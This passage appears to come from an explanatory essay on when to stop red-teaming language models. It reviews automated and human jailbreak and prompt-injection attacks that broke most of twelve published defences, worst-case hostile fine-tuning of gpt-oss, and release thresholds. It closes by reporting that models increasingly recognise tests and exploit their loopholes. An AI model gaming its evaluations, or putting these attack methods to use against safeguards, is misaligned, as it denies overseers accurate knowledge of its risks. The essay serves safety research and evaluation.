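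The defender improved on every set, but it remained much weaker on the last two. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may be because training used a narrow range of attacks. A competing method, AdvGame, started from the same defender and reduced the last two figures to 8.5% and 10.3%, although it made the model refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The attack reward had levelled off while the defender still had many known weaknesses.

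The rule would be even less reliable with a weak attacker. When the team skipped the attacker's preliminary training, the defender quickly dominated, because blocking poor attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Over three runs, the success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 32% instead of 22%, though it varied a lot.

### Twelve defences and a fixed set of attacks

Many developers have used a simpler rule. They collect known attacks and work on the defence until those attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The defences used special instructions to the model, training on examples of attacks, separate filters, or tests that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know.

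The team attacked 12 defences with reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, gradients and human competitors, choosing the methods to suit each defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker received a description of the defence and had five tries per session, with feedback after each. It ran 32 sessions for each case and updated its policy across them. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks. Overall, the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

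The evolutionary search works like a breeding programme. A language model rewrites promising attacks, another scores the results, and the best survive to be rewritten again. The table compares it with a standard fixed attack on two models, with and without some of the defences:

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
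|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filters suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. A developer who stopped there would have found nothing to fix, although a search could break the model in three-quarters of cases. Developers also can't use the fixed attack to rank the defences, because its success rate is 0% against all of them.

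The search also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. On another model, it beat MELON 95% of the time with that knowledge and 76% of the time without it. For developers who hope to keep a defence secret, the lower figure would depend on it staying secret.

A fixed set of attacks is useful for checking that an update hasn't undone an earlier fix. But a model's resistance to those attacks is almost no reason to stop searching, because the developer has already had the chance to fit the defence to them.

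### The search that stopped at 69%

The evolutionary search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries it could make per scenario, yet it missed some working attacks. It succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that human competitors had also attacked, while the humans together succeeded in all 29.

The comparison favours the humans in that hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the search ran only once on each and its results varied a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues think that several parallel runs would have done much better. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The lesson for stopping is mostly that effort and variety matter, since a large crowd contains many different starting points.

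This also helps explain why humans won here but lost to GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, while the later comparison used average success rates. GPT-Red is also a much stronger attacker than the 2025 search. Neither result shows that people or machines alone are enough.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. At most, evaluators can try hard to break it and fail. They also don't limit the attacker to a small computing budget, because a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day shouldn't count as secure. Tseng and colleagues' effort-based definition may suit a Go program, but a language model with millions of users should stay safe even if someone spends a day attacking it.

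### Fine-tuning for the worst case

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can retrain the model as well as prompt it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied this threat before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss. They trained the model as an attacker would, making it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker was skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computation, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

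The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0%. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges. They used a separate set of challenges, Cybench, for early stopping, which means ending training once scores on that set level off. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They describe no comparable stopping rule for the biology training.

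The team used early stopping to decide when to end a single training run. They also tried imitating a stronger model's solutions and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts at the hacking challenges, to judge whether a different method would have achieved much more. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. The team estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

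OpenAI based the release decision on a comparison with a fixed level of danger. It had already judged its o3 model to be below "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the others. It did not beat o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field.

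### Objections to the fine-tuning study

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training data was small and left out important skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software. The model had only simple tools, and they did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, so even an accurate maximum on these tests would be an imperfect measure of harm.

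Outside review had limits too. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made 17 recommendations on the method after OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This is a sensible way to improve a study before a deadline, but it leaves out any attack that takes longer to develop, and an attacker with the published weights can take longer.

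The study is good evidence of what a capable team could do in 2025, particularly since the team had OpenAI's own training methods. It is much weaker evidence about the worst case over the model's lifetime, because later attackers can use better methods and new data. The researchers point out another weakness in the comparison with existing models, which is that a series of releases can each add only a little risk and still add up to a dangerous total.

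The approach has since spread beyond OpenAI. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It calls worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing the weights of the most capable models.

They write that tests that retrain the model provide "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing. This is wrong in the sense of "upper bound" used for proofs. Retraining gives the attacker more options, but the score of any particular retrained model is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

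### Rules in use

These projects ended their searches, or parts of them, in different ways:

| Rule | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spend a budget | GPT-Red's computation; 800 queries in the evolutionary search | Attacks that take longer to find |
| Stop at a plateau | AdvGRPO's final defender; the hacking run on gpt-oss | Attacks that the current method rarely tries |
| Get below a target | Retrained gpt-oss stays below High capability | Stronger methods, and harms outside the tests |
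| Wait until outside testers find nothing new | A possible rule for human testing | Attacks that few testers would find |
| Keep testing | OpenAI's attackers since GPT-5.2 | Nothing in principle, but it doesn't decide when to release |

The rule about outside testers depends on how many testers there are and how long they work, even though it sounds the most independent. In one challenge from Nasr and colleagues' competition, only about 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. If each submission independently had that chance of success, a small team making 100 submissions would have an 82% chance of finding nothing. The competition's larger crowd did find attacks. Kaur's evidential ceiling applies here too, because a few testers finding nothing is only weak evidence against rare failures.

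A developer can combine the rules, but should decide in advance which one takes precedence. If a run reaches its budget while attacks are still improving, the developer should treat the result as unfinished, even if the success rate is below the target.

### The case for a permanent search

The strongest reason to keep searching is that both the defender and the set of possible attacks keep changing. Once a model has access to email, strangers can write to it. An update can reopen an old weakness, and a better attacker can find one that was already there. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after material changes to a model's training, design, tools or form of release. The list should also include the discovery of a new kind of attack, which can make an old result obsolete even when the model hasn't changed.

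Continued testing is most useful when the developer can act on the results. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, add filters or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies or make anyone install a fix, but it can still use later tests to warn users and inform the next release.

### The case for a release threshold

A developer can't decide whether to release a model if it never stops searching for attacks. If any undiscovered attack were enough to prevent release, no language model could ever pass. Waiting also keeps people from using the model and outside researchers from studying it. A threshold determines when the developer must decide, and setting it in advance makes it harder to stop at a conveniently good result.

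Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can release the weights of models in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification. Models in the yellow zone call for a restricted or gradual release, and those in the red zone for suspension. They argue that thresholds should be stricter for open weights because developers lose most of their controls after release. As an example of a gradual release, they cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which security partners tested before the company widened access and finally published the weights.

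A threshold such as "less than 4% of attacks succeed" is useful only if the developer states the number of attempts and the budget, and the attacker has trained against the current model. Even then, the developer has to decide what to do if the search ends without a clear answer.

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies faced that problem in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. Such caution seems right when a missed attack could be catastrophic. But the same question then arises for the safeguards, which need an adversarial search of their own. Bengio and colleagues warn that such testing has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit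 loopholes in the tests.
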